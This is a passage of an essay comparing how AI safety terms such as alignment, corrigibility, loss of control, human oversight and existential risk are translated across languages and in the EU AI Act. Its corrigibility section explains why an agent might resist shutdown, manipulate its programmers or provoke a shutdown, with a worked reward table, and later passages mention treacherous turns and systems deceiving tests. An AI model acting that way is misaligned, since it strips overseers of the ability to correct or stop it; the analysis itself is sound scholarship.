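The French word is *alignement*. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, titled a 2025 call for proposals *Fonds d'alignement* and called the field *recherche sur l'alignement* ("research on alignment"). The word also describes things in a row, such as the long lines of standing stones at Carnac in Brittany. The verb phrase *s'aligner sur* somebody means to adopt that person's position, and a politician who does so too readily looks weak. A French newcomer may therefore be quicker than a Chinese one to take alignment to mean obedience.

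German has *Ausrichtung* ("orientation"), which the translators of the EU's AI Act used in 2024. The word fits Arbital's comparison of alignment to pointing a rocket better than *alignment* itself does, and it hardly suggests obedience. Its weakness is that almost anything can have an *Ausrichtung*, including an antenna or a political party, so *die Ausrichtung der KI* could easily mean the direction in which AI research is heading.

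*Ausrichtung* also has a fixed meaning in EU procedure. The Council of the European Union's *Vorschlag für eine Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2022) sets out the member states' position on the AI Act and is subtitled *Allgemeine Ausrichtung* ("general approach"). Someone who searches the Act's German papers for *Ausrichtung* will therefore find the Council's negotiating position. German writers on AI often keep the English word *Alignment* instead, as they do with *Safety* and *Security*. This avoids both confusions, but newcomers may not understand the English term.

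*Alineación* and *alineamiento*, both from the verb *alinear* ("to line up"), are normal Spanish translations of "alignment". *Alineación* suggests geometry and is also the word for a football team's starting line-up. *Alineamiento* suggests political loyalty, because countries that joined neither side in the Cold War were *no alineados* ("non-aligned"), and *alinearse con* somebody means taking that person's side. The EU's translators used neither word in the passage of the AI Act that mentions alignment.

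### When the word is already taken

Japanese researchers in language technology were using アライメント long before it became an AI safety term. In their field, 単語アライメント (*tango araimento*, "word alignment") means finding which words in a sentence correspond to which words in its translation. Miao, Nagata and Tsuruoka (2025) give the example of a sentence about the shogun Ashikaga Yoshimitsu. The program has to pair 足利 with "ashikaga" and 義満 with "yoshimitsu", even though the names are in the opposite order in the English sentence. Researchers developed the technique in the early 1990s to improve statistical machine translation.

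English has the same clash, and Japanese borrowed it along with the word. The prefix 単語 ("word") normally prevents confusion, but specialists drop it once the subject is clear. Miao and colleagues do so in a heading about combining the word pairs that a model finds in each direction. They also judge their systems by the "alignment error rate", which measures how far a system's word pairs differ from those that people marked by hand. Their best result for Japanese and English, with a large language model, is 11.64%, compared with 13.93% for an earlier method. An AI safety researcher who saw only the 11.64% and the name of the measure could wrongly conclude that the model was unsafe.

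Adding another word to a search for アライメント used to separate the two meanings well, but it works less well now that both fields study the same systems. Miao and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, a model that safety researchers also use, so adding "LLM" to the search will still find their paper. Adding "preference" is unreliable too. Training a model on people's preferences is a standard alignment method, but the paper's bibliography also lists *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation*. Adding 価値 ("value") is more reliable, though it misses every safety paper that doesn't mention values.

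### Two spellings and some strays

The loanword also has two spellings, アライメント (*araimento*) and アラインメント (*arainmento*), because Japanese writers disagree about whether to keep the first *n* (ン) of "alignment". An exact search for one spelling misses the other. Searching for their shared beginning, アライ (*arai*), doesn't help either, because it also finds the surname Arai written in katakana. Searching is easier in Spanish, where *alinea* followed by a wildcard finds both nouns.

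Okamoto's own publications use both spellings, so a reader who searches for only one would miss some of them. The bibliography of the 2024 paper lists three earlier papers by Okamoto with alignment in their titles. The two from 2023 use アラインメント and the one from 2024 uses アライメント. The 2024 paper itself has アライメント in its title and keywords but uses アラインメント once in the text.

Miao and colleagues also use both spellings, so the fields have not each settled on their own. Some search engines treat the two as equivalent, but library catalogues and PDF readers often don't, so it helps to search for both.

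Automatic translation adds further variants. SEOFAI's online glossary entry *model alignment* uses モデル整合性 (*moderu seigōsei*, "model consistency") in its heading and モデル アラインメント (*moderu arainmento*) in the first line of its explanation. The explanation is mostly in English with Japanese terms inserted, so both terms probably came from software rather than a translator.

The machine-translated article from March 2026 is worse. It is a Japanese version of *AI Alignment, Catastrophic Risk, and Why Governments Are Finally Paying Attention* (2026), and it translates "AI alignment" as AI対列 (*AI tairetsu*, roughly "AI facing rows"), a term Japanese readers would not recognise. Fortunately, the software left the English word in brackets the first time. In a famous thought experiment about an AI that converts everything into paperclips, it also changed the paperclips to paper clamps. Better translation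 software would avoid these mistakes, and one bad page is weak evidence of what most Japanese readers see. But pages like this end up in search results, and a newcomer has no way of knowing that 対列 and アライメント are supposed to mean the same thing.

### Aligned with what?

"Aligned" needs an object, but English writers on AI often leave it out. Andy Matuschak's note *AI alignment* (2023) calls "aligned with what?!" a very serious problem. Translators can't restore an omitted object, but when the object is stated, they can change how the AI relates to it.

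The EU's AI Act allows a direct comparison because it has equal legal force in every official language. *Recital 110*, one of the numbered paragraphs that explain the reasons for the law, covers the risks of very capable models. The European Commission's English text mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The table compares this phrase with the European Union's French, German and Spanish texts, all from July 2024.

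| Language | Wording | Literal sense | Who adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | alignment with human intent | | open |
| French | alignement sur l'intention humaine | "alignment on human intention" | the system, to a model it has to follow |
| German | Ausrichtung auf menschliche Absicht | "orientation towards human intention" | the system, towards a target |
| Spanish | armonización con la intención humana | "harmonisation with human intention" | possibly both sides |

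All four versions keep the object, so readers can at least tell that alignment is related to what people intend. Most of the difference in meaning comes from the prepositions. French *sur* and German *auf* imply that the system is adjusted to fit human intention, which is the usual technical sense. They are more precise than English *with*, which could mean that either side adjusts to the other. English writers seem to switch between prepositions without noticing. For example, the conference call that Language Log quoted describes systems as "aligned with human values" in one sentence and "aligned to" people's preferences a little later.

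*Armonización* is the least accurate of the translations. It suggests mutual adjustment, as when two singers harmonise, which Bensinger worried about in the phrase "value alignment". In EU law, it also means replacing differing national rules with common ones. A few recitals later, the same Spanish text uses *normas armonizadas* ("harmonised standards") for the technical standards that companies can follow to show that they comply. A Spanish lawyer could reasonably suppose that *armonización con la intención humana* is some kind of legal procedure. The French and German texts also contain the term "harmonised standards", but they avoid this problem by using a different word for alignment.

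The Spanish translator also rendered "unintended" as *no deseados* ("unwanted") and put it at the end of the sentence, directly after *intención humana*. The masculine plural ending shows that it describes the problems, but someone reading quickly might think the sentence is about unwanted human intentions. The meaning shifts slightly too, because an unintended problem is one that nobody planned, while nearly every problem is unwanted.

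Another phrase in the German version of the law causes a different confusion. Article 1 of the European Union's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024) says that the law should promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. The University of Potsdam's edition of the German text, *Die Bestimmungen der KI-VO (EU) 2024/1689 und die jeweils zugehörigen Erwägungsgründe* (2025), has *auf den Menschen ausgerichtet* ("oriented towards the human being") for "human-centric". *Ausgerichtet* comes from the same verb as *Ausrichtung*, so a German reader might conclude that Article 1 requires aligned AI and that the recital explains what can go wrong with it.

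English separates the two ideas. "Human-centric" describes whom the technology should serve and is a political aim of the whole law, while alignment with human intent is a property that a particular model may or may not have. French and Spanish also keep them separate. The French text of a regulation amending the Act (Council of the European Union, 2026) has *axée sur l'humain* ("centred on the human"), and the Spanish text that the European Parliament (2024) adopted has *centrada en el ser humano* ("centred on the human being"). The German phrase is idiomatic, and the confusion is harmless within German, but someone could translate it back as "human-aligned AI" and then report that European law requires alignment.

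The recital gives alignment an object but does not specify whose intent counts. It lists "intentional misuse" as a source of risk separate from alignment, which suggests that a model that helps a criminal exactly as the criminal wishes is aligned but misused. The first section called this sense of alignment aimability.

Okamoto comes to the opposite conclusion. Okamoto notes that alignment has no established definition and proposes one, making an AI go along with 人間の意図した目標や社会規範 (*ningen no ito shita mokuhyō ya shakai kihan*, "the goals people intend and social norms"). Okamoto finds intended goals too narrow on their own, because a lawyer can't call it successful alignment when an AI obeys a user's instruction to do something illegal.

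Okamoto also rejects ethics as the second half of the definition. Many acts are illegal without being particularly unethical, which is why companies employ compliance departments. Ethical norms also change without a clear date. When Okamoto was a child, hospital waiting rooms had ashtrays, and Okamoto's parents apologized after Okamoto asked a patient to stop smoking. Smoking there later became wrong, but only the law against it has a date that anyone can look up. The paper's main practical example is copyright. An image generator that follows ordinary people's sense of decency may still produce a picture that is legally too similar to someone else's, and judging this takes legal expertise.

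This is a good argument for including the law, but including it means that what a model should be aligned with depends on the country. Under Okamoto's definition, a chatbot in China that refuses to discuss a forbidden subject is following a social norm, and in that respect is better aligned than one that answers. Colville would count the same refusal as part of the danger, so the two would disagree about whether the model is aligned even if they agreed on how it behaves.

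The Chinese compound 价值对齐 ("value alignment") has the opposite problem from the recital's, because it refers to values but not intentions. It doesn't specify whose values, so readers have to fill them in. Somebody who has just read China's standard for generative AI might well think of core socialist values, while an American reader of "value alignment" would probably think of something else. The translation is correct in both directions, so neither reader has any reason to suspect a difference.

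### A definition in British Sign Language

Signers of British Sign Language can spell out an English term on their fingers, which leaves its meaning as open as a Japanese loanword does. Explaining the term in signs requires choosing a meaning. The undated entry in the Scottish Sensory Centre's *BSL AI Glossary* defines alignment, in English translation, as the process of "designing, constraining, and guiding" a system so that its behaviour and outputs stay consistent with human goals, values and safety requirements. This definition is fuller than most of those in research papers.

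The entry settles several questions that the written renderings leave open. Under its definition, only the system adjusts, because humans set the standards. Alignment is also something people do to a system, whereas many researchers use the word for a property of the system. It has three objects, so both a user's goals and wider human values count. The definition doesn't cover conflicts between these, such as when a user's goal is to get around a safety requirement.

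The glossary defines alignment by behaviour and outputs, which is its most consequential choice. An AI that behaves well only until it is strong enough to turn against people (a "treacherous turn") would fit the first sentence of this definition until it turned, but researchers who worry about a takeover would call it misaligned all along. This is probably the right simplification for a glossary of school subjects, since pupils will mostly encounter alignment as the reason a chatbot refuses to do something.

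The entry is a little inconsistent about how much alignment can achieve. It says that no system can be made entirely free of risk, but also that alignment "ensures" that a system operates within human standards. "Aims to ensure" would be more accurate. Still, a deaf pupil who reads or watches this entry learns more about alignment than a hearing pupil who sees only the English word.

### Opposites from another root

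CIFAR's French translators kept the visible link between *alignment* and *misaligned*. The title is *Fonds d'alignement*, and the call is for projects that reduce the risks from *systèmes d'intelligence artificielle désalignés* ("misaligned artificial intelligence systems").

The prefix changes the meaning slightly. French *dé-* often marks the undoing of something, as in *débrancher* ("to unplug"), so *désaligné* may suggest a system that used to be aligned and no longer is. English *mis-* implies only that something is wrong, and many researchers worry about systems that were never aligned. The call helps readers somewhat, because one of its two opening questions is how to design systems that don't attempt dangerous actions at all. But *désalignés* has no object there, so readers have to infer from these questions what the systems are out of line with.

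The English words "alignment" and "misalignment" are visibly opposites, but the Chinese terms in Tsinghua's glossary have no visible connection. Its entry on loss of control gives 价值对齐 for "value alignment", and in a definition from a white paper on AI agents, "objective-function misalignment" is 目标函数失配 (*mubiao hanshu shipei*, "objective function losing its match"). An objective function is the formula that defines success for a system. 失配 is an engineering term for parts that don't match, such as electrical components with different resistance.

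The Chinese text may not use 失配, translated as "misalignment", as the opposite of 对齐 ("alignment"). A formula that fails to match what people want is one of several causes of misalignment, and "mismatch" would have been a more literal translation. If the two terms are not meant as opposites, the English version has created a connection that the Chinese text does not make. 失配 shares its first character, 失 (*shi*, "lose"), with 失控 (*shikong*, "loss of control"), the subject of the entry, so a Chinese reader may associate misalignment more readily with losing control than with alignment. Anyone who searches only for 对齐 will miss this passage about the failure of alignment.

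The other renderings vary in how well they meet Zhao's requirement that a good term produce derivatives. German can form *Fehlausrichtung* ("faulty orientation") from *Ausrichtung*, and Spanish can form *desalineado* from *alinear*. The AI Act's *armonización* is much less useful. In EU law, a *producto no armonizado* is a product not covered by common European rules, so *un modelo no armonizado* would suggest a model that the legislation doesn't cover rather than one with the wrong goals.

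### One book, three covers

Brian Christian's book kept the term "alignment" in its English title, but its publishers explained it in the subtitle. *The alignment problem* (Christian, 2021), the American edition from W. W. Norton, is subtitled "Machine Learning and Human Values". Another English edition, *The Alignment Problem* (Christian), has the subtitle "How Can Artificial Intelligence Learn Human Values?". The descriptions of both editions introduce the phrase as one that researchers or experts use. The publishers evidently thought that even English readers would need to be told what AI was supposed to align with.

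The Chinese edition moved part of the explanation into the title, 人机对齐 (*renji duiqi*, "human–machine alignment"). This names both parties, which neither English title does, and drops the word "problem". But someone who reads only the title can't tell which party has to adjust and, since the human comes first, might think the book is about people adapting to machines. The subtitle, 如何让人工智能学习人类价值观 (*ruhe rang rengong zhineng xuexi renlei jiazhiguan*, "how to get artificial intelligence to learn human values"), makes clear that the machines have to adjust. It also uses 价值观 (*jiazhiguan*), the word for the values a person holds, while the technical compound has only 价值 (*jiazhi*), which can also mean what something is worth.

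## Corrigibility, control and oversight

Developers seldom get a system's goals exactly right the first time, so they need to be able to change them later. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online essay, argues that a smart AI would by default prevent this if it found a way. A corrigible system would allow it. Most languages have a word for "correctable", but it also describes ordinary software. Policy documents usually refer to control or oversight instead. These words are more familiar, but they describe what people can do to a system, not how the system responds.

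### What the English word requires

Soares and colleagues explain why they expect an agent to resist correction. Suppose an agent pursues a goal U and then learns that its programmers meant to give it another goal, U\*. The agent still judges its options by U, and it will do less for U if the programmers replace that goal with U\*. It may therefore understand perfectly well that they made a mistake and still have a reason to stop them from fixing it.

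On their account, a corrigible agent meets at least four requirements:

- It tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down even as it modifies itself or creates new systems, so any agent it builds has to be corrigible too.

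Only the first requirement closely matches the dictionary sense of "corrigible", because the others also apply when nobody is trying to correct anything.

A system that would resist correction if it could is not corrigible. Soares and colleagues consider adding penalties for behaviors such as deception or blocking the shutdown button, but find this unsatisfactory because the agent would still have a reason to look for ways of influencing its programmers that the penalties don't cover. They compare this to dealing with a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooler to counteract the heater. They want an agent that never has a motive to resist, and translations usually lose this part of the meaning.

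Their simplest model shows that the opposite motive is also a problem. An agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent is scored on its normal work if they don't press the button, and gets a fixed reward for shutting down if they do. The programmers have to choose the size of that reward.

For example, suppose that normal work is worth 10 points and that there is a 50% chance the programmers will press the button. The agent can interfere to reduce that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but either choice lowers the value of its normal work to 9. With a shutdown reward of 4, leaving the programmers alone has an expected score of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, while reducing the chance of a press to 10% has an expected score of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5.

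| Reward for shutting down | Leave the programmers alone | Hinder the press | Provoke the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | **8.5** | 4.5 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

If the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent does best by keeping people away from the shutdown button. If it is too high, the agent does best by getting them to press it, and Soares and colleagues warn that it might deliberately cause harm to alarm them into doing so. A system that is eager to be switched off is therefore not corrigible, but a word meaning "can be corrected" does not convey this. Setting the reward equal to the value of normal work removes the incentives to prevent or cause shutdown in this small model. However, Soares and colleagues had no proposal that demonstrably met all their conditions, which include passing the shutdown behaviour on to successors.

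Later papers also address who does the correcting. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) treats corrigibility as one proposal for keeping people in control. It requires an agent to follow a human overseer's instructions without influencing the overseer inappropriately. *Corrigibility Transformation* calls a goal corrigible if it allows changes that people request "through designated channels". By that definition, a model that refused changes from a thief could still be corrigible, though a reader might hesitate to call it "correctable".

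### Words for "can be corrected"

The available renderings mostly translate the two parts of the English word, "correct" and "-ibility".

| Language | Rendering | Literal sense | What the adjective or verb usually describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | corrigibilité | "correctability" | faults that somebody can put right |
| German | Korrigierbarkeit | "correctability" | a typing error, or short sight |
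| Spanish | corrigibilidad | "correctability" | mistakes and defects |
| Japanese | 訂正可能性 (*teisei kanōsei*) | "possibility of correction" | errors in a text or statement |

The evidence for the French *corrigibilité*, German *Korrigierbarkeit* and Spanish *corrigibilidad* is weak. All three are entries in SEOFAI's online glossary, which switches into English mid-sentence. The entries show that the words are easy to form, but not that researchers use them. The Spanish word also looks slightly foreign, because the normal adjective is *corregible* and a Spanish speaker would expect *corregibilidad*. A search for either spelling may miss the other.

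Chinese translators could use 可纠正性 (*ke jiuzheng xing*, "capacity for being put right") or 可修正性 (*ke xiuzheng xing*, "capacity for being revised"). Chinese speakers use 纠正 for errors and bad habits, and 修正 for plans, figures and laws. 修正 is also part of 修正主义 (*xiuzheng zhuyi*, "revisionism"), which was for decades a serious accusation in Communist politics. 可纠正性 seems better, since people can 纠正 somebody's behaviour. But both terms begin with 可 ("can be"), so they describe what other people can do.

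In Japanese, 修正可能性 (*shūsei kanōsei*, "possibility of modification") would be slightly better than 訂正可能性 (*teisei kanōsei*, "possibility of correction"), because operators may want to change a system that has made no mistake. A newcomer could not guess the meaning of a loanword such as コリジビリティ (*korijibiriti*). For this term that may be an advantage, since the newcomer might look the word up but would have no reason to look up "possibility of correction".

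SEOFAI's glossary adds a further confusion by defining a corrigible AI as one that can recognise when its own actions are wrong, or out of line with the user's goals, and adjust. This is closer to self-correction, and a system can correct itself without being corrigible. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction and learns how from their reactions. Its programmers assume that they can express dissatisfaction if it does something alarming. The agent might well learn from the programmers whether opiates or stimulants work better, but they should still expect it to resist when they try to turn it off to stop it drugging people.

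English speakers make a similar mistake. In the discussion of *Why corrigibility matters if it matters at all*, one contributor argues that corrigibility is already here, on the grounds that when Elon Musk's chatbot Grok started promoting Nazism in July 2025, its developers fixed it within the week. The fix shows that Grok was correctable in the ordinary sense, but it is little evidence of what a system would do if it could interfere with the repair.

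The opposite, *incorrigible*, keeps more of its meaning in translation. In English, French and Spanish (*incorregible*), an incorrigible liar is someone who keeps lying however often other people object. German normally calls such a person *unverbesserlich* ("unimprovable"). All these words imply a stubbornness that "correctable" lacks. But people often use them affectionately, so *une IA incorrigible* might sound more mischievous than dangerous.

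### One sentence there and back

An alignment researcher would read the sentence "The new model is more capable but less corrigible" as a warning that the model is more likely to work against people who try to change it or switch it off.

A literal French translation is *Le nouveau modèle est plus performant, mais moins corrigible*. Larousse's *Traduction de corrigible* translates the French adjective as "rectifiable", so a translator could put the sentence back into English as "The new model performs better but is less rectifiable." A manager who read that would probably conclude that the model's bugs are harder to fix.

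With the Japanese term from the table, the sentence becomes 新しいモデルは高性能だが、訂正可能性は低い (*atarashii moderu wa kōseinō da ga, teisei kanōsei wa hikui*). But 可能性が低い (*kanōsei ga hikui*, "the possibility is low") is the everyday way to say that something is unlikely, so a translator could easily turn the sentence back into English as "The new model is powerful, but a correction is unlikely", which sounds as if it is about the company's plans.

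The dictionary DiQt, which uses 訂正可能性, has a more helpful example, in which researchers stress the property's importance in designing autonomous systems that people can safely change after deployment. The word "safely" suggests that something could go wrong during the change, but not that the system itself might cause the problem.

In both languages, the translator can avoid the problem by replacing the adjective with a verb. *Il s'oppose davantage aux corrections* ("it opposes corrections more") keeps nearly all its meaning when translated back into English. CIFAR's *Fonds d'alignement Demande de propositions* (2025) makes a similar distinction in plain French between designing systems that don't attempt dangerous actions and preventing such actions. A system that is only prevented from taking dangerous actions may still be inclined to resist.

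### 可控: the overseer's power

Chinese official writing uses the word 可控 (*kekong*, "controllable") in the old slogan about AI that is safe, reliable and controllable. Readers in ministries and companies already know the word, so translators will be tempted to use it for "corrigible".

A model can be 可控 ("controllable") without being corrigible, for example if it keeps trying to escape from a well-guarded computer and failing. A model that would accept any correction from its developer may be corrigible, but if it has been stolen and now runs on the thief's machine, it is no longer 可控 by the developer.

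可控 can also describe the content a model generates, rather than the whole system. In a passage that Tsinghua CISS reprints, the governance framework of September 2025 describes "safety guardrails" for large models. These are sets of rules and classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs to ensure the 可控性 (*kekongxing*, "controllability"), compliance and safety of the generated content. A filter that blocks an answer makes the content controllable without changing how the model responds to correction.

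English policy terms also describe the overseer's powers, as 可控 does. The Brookings Institution (2024) glossary, which American experts wrote for a dialogue with Chinese counterparts, defines AI controllability as the ability to understand, regulate and manage a system's decision-making process and output. It also defines "governability", which includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. American and Chinese officials who discuss "controllable" AI may therefore understand each other quite well, but they will not be discussing corrigibility.

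Controllability also suits a rule better because it is easier to test than a disposition. An inspector can press a stop button and see whether the system halts, but a deceptive system might cooperate during a test of its disposition.

### 失控 and "loss of control"

The Chinese for "loss of control" is 失控 (*shikong*, "lose control"), a common word also used of cars, crowds and tempers. Li Qiang, who directs the Military Law Institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, wrote the Tsinghua CISS glossary's entry on it, dated 28 December 2025. Li finds that Chinese literature has no established definition of the word as applied to AI. In general use it means the opposite of control, so anyone defining it must first define control.

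Li distinguishes two dimensions of 失控. In the first, a thing fails to operate according to established rules or people's wishes. In the second, people lose the ability to operate and manage it. The Chinese text specifies that the "thing" may be a person or a machine, while the English version has only "a system". If a driver falls asleep, the car is 失控 in the second sense, even if it is working perfectly.

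Li's proposed definition for AI keeps both dimensions, either of which is sufficient. A system is out of control if it does not operate according to the objectives that humans intended, or if humans cannot effectively oversee and intervene in its operation. The Brookings Institution glossary defines loss of control as a context in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system. It lists the system's misalignment and its capability for deception, self-improvement and self-replication as possible causes.

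Under the American definition, misalignment is therefore one possible cause of losing control, but under the first half of Li's definition it is already a loss of control. Read literally, Li's wording would include a chatbot that misunderstands its task for ten minutes before someone switches it off. Li probably intends something narrower.

The official Chinese use of 失控 is broader still. Li also quotes a passage from the governance framework on 核生化导武器知识、能力失控 (*he-sheng-hua-dao wuqi zhishi, nengli shikong*, "loss of control over nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons knowledge and capabilities"). The fear is that terrorists could learn from a model how to design and make such weapons. The knowledge would then be out of control, even if the model does exactly what its user asks and its developer can switch it off at any time. Writers in English usually call this misuse or proliferation,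 and seldom "loss of control".

| Case | Li's proposed definition | American definition |
|---|---|---|
| A model pursues the wrong goal, but its operators notice and can stop it | loss of control | not loss of control |
| A model does what people intended, but nobody can supervise or stop it | loss of control | loss of control |
| A chatbot that its company can switch off helps a terrorist make a nerve agent | not clearly, though the official framework uses 失控 for this | not loss of control |

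The third case matters most in diplomacy. As part of a joint response to 失控 risks, the framework calls for tighter management of what people use AI for, and for requirements on its use in nuclear, biological, chemical and missile settings. If China and the United States agreed to cooperate on "loss of control", Chinese officials could reasonably expect the talks to cover terrorists' use of AI, while American officials prepared to discuss AI systems that copy themselves.

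The bilingual text makes the range of meanings of 失控 harder to notice. The phrase 失控风险 (*shikong fengxian*, "loss-of-control risks") is "loss-of-control AI risks" in one heading, but "uncontrolled risks" in a sentence on threats to human survival. The second translation could mean any dangers that nobody is managing. Under the framework, developers should also test for 技术失控 (*jishu shikong*, "technical loss of control"), but the English omits "technical", which may help to separate a runaway system from leaked knowledge. In the English passage on weapons, extremists may acquire the knowledge "without insufficient management", which reverses the meaning of the Chinese.

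Li suggests that two international law tests of a state's control over an armed group could apply by analogy if "the AI system" replaced the group. A state has overall control of a group if it finances, trains, equips or supports the group and also organises, coordinates or plans its military actions. Effective control requires proof that the state directly ordered the acts in question.

The analogy helps more in deciding who should answer for a system's actions than in deciding whether anyone can stop it. A company that trained a model and planned its work might have overall control in the legal sense and still be unable to shut down a copy that had escaped. The stricter test fits even worse, because an autonomous agent chooses many of its actions, including harmless ones, without a direct order.

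In English, "out of control" also has a broader meaning when the subject is war. The Brookings Institution glossary has a separate entry for an "out of control AI-powered military crisis", which includes situations in which governments have little confidence that they can tell which of their actions will escalate the conflict. The weapons may all be working as designed. A Chinese translator could use 失控 here too, but would need to make clear that it describes the crisis and not necessarily the AI.

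### "Human oversight" in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act has a more modest aim. Makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for signs of trouble, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a "stop" button or something similar.

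| Language | Heading of Article 14 | Literal sense | Where else people meet the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Human oversight | | parliamentary committees; also a careless mistake |
| French | Contrôle humain | "human control" or "human checking" | ticket inspections, school tests |
| German | Menschliche Aufsicht | "human supervision" | exam invigilators, a company's supervisory board |
| Spanish | Supervisión humana | "human supervision" | managers and their staff |

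French *contrôle* has the widest range. It can mean command, as when a driver keeps *le contrôle* of a car, or inspection, as in *contrôle des billets* (ticket inspection) and *contrôle technique* (the regular roadworthiness test). A French company could conclude from the heading that it complies if someone inspects a sample of the system's decisions every month. That would not be enough, because people must be able to intervene while the system is running.

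Somebody translating from French into English could make the opposite mistake by rendering *contrôle humain* as "human control". That suggests a person has to direct the system, which is more than the article demands. It requires that people can step in, but a system may otherwise make many decisions without them. Unlike the English "oversight", *contrôle* also appears in the phrase for "loss of control", *perte de contrôle*, so a French reader may take *contrôle humain* for a rule against AI escaping human command. The article's stop button would be relevant to that danger, but the everyday cases are closer to a recruiter overruling a bad recommendation.

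The German and Spanish headings avoid this. *Aufsicht* suggests someone responsible who is present and may step in, like a lifeguard, and is probably the closest of the three to the English. The Spanish heading uses *supervisión*, but the text says that people must be able to keep the systems *vigilados* ("watched"). Taken alone, that word could suggest watching without being able to intervene.

Canadian French has an alternative to *contrôle*: a CIFAR document uses *surveillance humaine* for human oversight of AI. *Surveillance* doesn't imply command, but the document also uses it for monitoring, as in a passage where people read a model's messages to make sure that it isn't hiding anything. A French reader therefore can't always tell whether the overseers have any power to act on what they see.

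The confusion is greater with *surveillance évolutive*, CIFAR's term for "scalable oversight". *Évolutif* is a standard French word for "scalable" in computing, but to most people it means "evolving", so a newcomer may think the term refers to a surveillance system that is regularly upgraded. The document explains that the aim is to reward an AI's desirable behaviour correctly even when people can no longer judge it well. One method is to have two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, who decides which gave the more truthful and useful information. This is a way of training a system, which neither *surveillance* nor *contrôle* suggests.

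## Existential risk

In Bostrom's sense, "existential risk" covers human extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The term describes the severity of an outcome, whatever its cause, so it applies to asteroids and nuclear war as well as to AI. "Loss of control" instead describes what happens between a system and the people running it.

A newcomer has to infer the meaning of "existential risk" from the adjective "existential", which is difficult even in English. English speakers call doubts about the purpose of their lives an existential crisis, and they may call a free website an existential threat to a local newspaper. In other languages, the nearest adjective can mislead readers more by suggesting philosophy or money problems such as unpaid rent.

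### Philosophy, livelihood or survival

French *risque existentiel* and Spanish *riesgo existencial* are word-for-word translations of the English, and anyone who knows the English term will recognise them. Other readers are more likely to know the adjective from existentialist philosophy or from *une crise existentielle* or *una crisis existencial*, a personal crisis about the meaning of one's life, and may think the risk is of that kind. If the subject is an asteroid, the context rules out that reading. Context helps less with AI, because many writers do worry that intelligent machines will leave people feeling useless, and *le risque existentiel de l'IA* could describe that worry too.

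German *existenzielles Risiko* has the same problem, and it can also suggest a threat to someone's income, because *Existenz* also means livelihood. Somebody who starts a business is an *Existenzgründer* ("founder of an existence"), and a rent increase can be *existenzbedrohend* ("threatening to existence") for a baker. A German illustrator may well agree that AI is an existential risk but mean that it is taking away commissions. The adjective also has two accepted spellings, *existenziell* and *existentiell*, so an exact search for one misses the other.

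Chinese translators have to choose between 生存风险 (*shengcun fengxian*, "survival risk") and 存在风险 (*cunzai fengxian*, "existence risk"). The second looks more faithful, but its first word, 存在, is also an everyday verb meaning "there is". The UK government's Chinese summary of the 2025 international report includes the question 通用型人工智能存在哪些风险 (*tongyongxing rengong zhineng cunzai naxie fengxian*, "what risks are there with general-purpose AI?"), and lists bias and copyright infringement among the answers. Without 哪些 ("which"), the question becomes a statement that general-purpose AI carries risks. A word-for-word translation of "AI existential risk", 人工智能存在风险, therefore reads as a complete sentence, "AI carries risks".

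Adding the suffix 性 (*xing*, "-ness") prevents this, because 存在性风险 (*cunzaixing fengxian*) can only be a noun phrase, but it is still bookish. Mathematicians use 存在性 when they ask whether an equation has a solution, and 存在主义 (*cunzai zhuyi*) is existentialism. 生存 (*shengcun*, "survival") is the better choice for general readers. The Chinese edition of *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord, has 生存性风险 (*shengcunxing fengxian*) in its subtitle. But 生存 can also mean just getting by, as in 生存权 (*shengcun quan*), a term in Chinese official writing on human rights that is translated in the English versions as "the right to subsistence".

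In Japanese, 存亡 (*sonbō*) joins the characters for "continue" and "perish", so 存亡リスク (*sonbō risuku*) clearly refers to whether something survives. 実存 (*jitsuzon*) is the existentialists' word for existence, and 実存的リスク (*jitsuzonteki risuku*) will make an educated reader think of Sartre. *AI risk*, an entry in SEOFAI's partly translated online glossary, has a third version, 存在論的リスク (*sonzaironteki risuku*, "ontological risk"). Ontology is the branch of philosophy that studies what exists. The entry explains the term, in English, as the danger that AI surpasses human intelligence and acts in ways that harm humanity, but the Japanese term doesn't convey this meaning. The translation is probably machine-generated, so it is weak evidence of what Japanese writers prefer, but it shows how easily "existential" can be translated as a philosophical term.

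The Korean term 실존적 위험 (*siljonjeok wiheom*) uses the Korean form of 実存 and brings to mind the same philosophers. In everyday Korean, 실존 also means "having really existed", as in 실존 인물 (*siljon inmul*), a real person rather than a fictional one. Ord's Korean publisher avoided the adjective in the main title, 사피엔스의 멸망 (*Sapienseu-ui myeolmang*, "the downfall of Sapiens").

| Rendering | Literal sense | What a newcomer probably thinks of | Room for cases in which humanity survives |
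|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese 生存风险 | "survival risk" | staying alive, or getting by | little |
| Chinese 存在性风险 | "existence-ness risk" | abstract existence | some |
| Japanese 存亡リスク | "survive-or-perish risk" | the end of a people, a village or a company | little |
| Japanese 実存的リスク | "existential risk" | existentialist philosophy | some |
| Japanese 存在論的リスク | "ontological risk" | the theory of what exists | some |
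| Korean 실존적 위험 | "existential risk" | existentialist philosophy, or something real | some |
| French risque existentiel | "existential risk" | a personal crisis | some |
| German existenzielles Risiko | "existential risk" | a lost livelihood | some |
| Spanish riesgo existencial | "existential risk" | a personal crisis | some |

### When everyone survives

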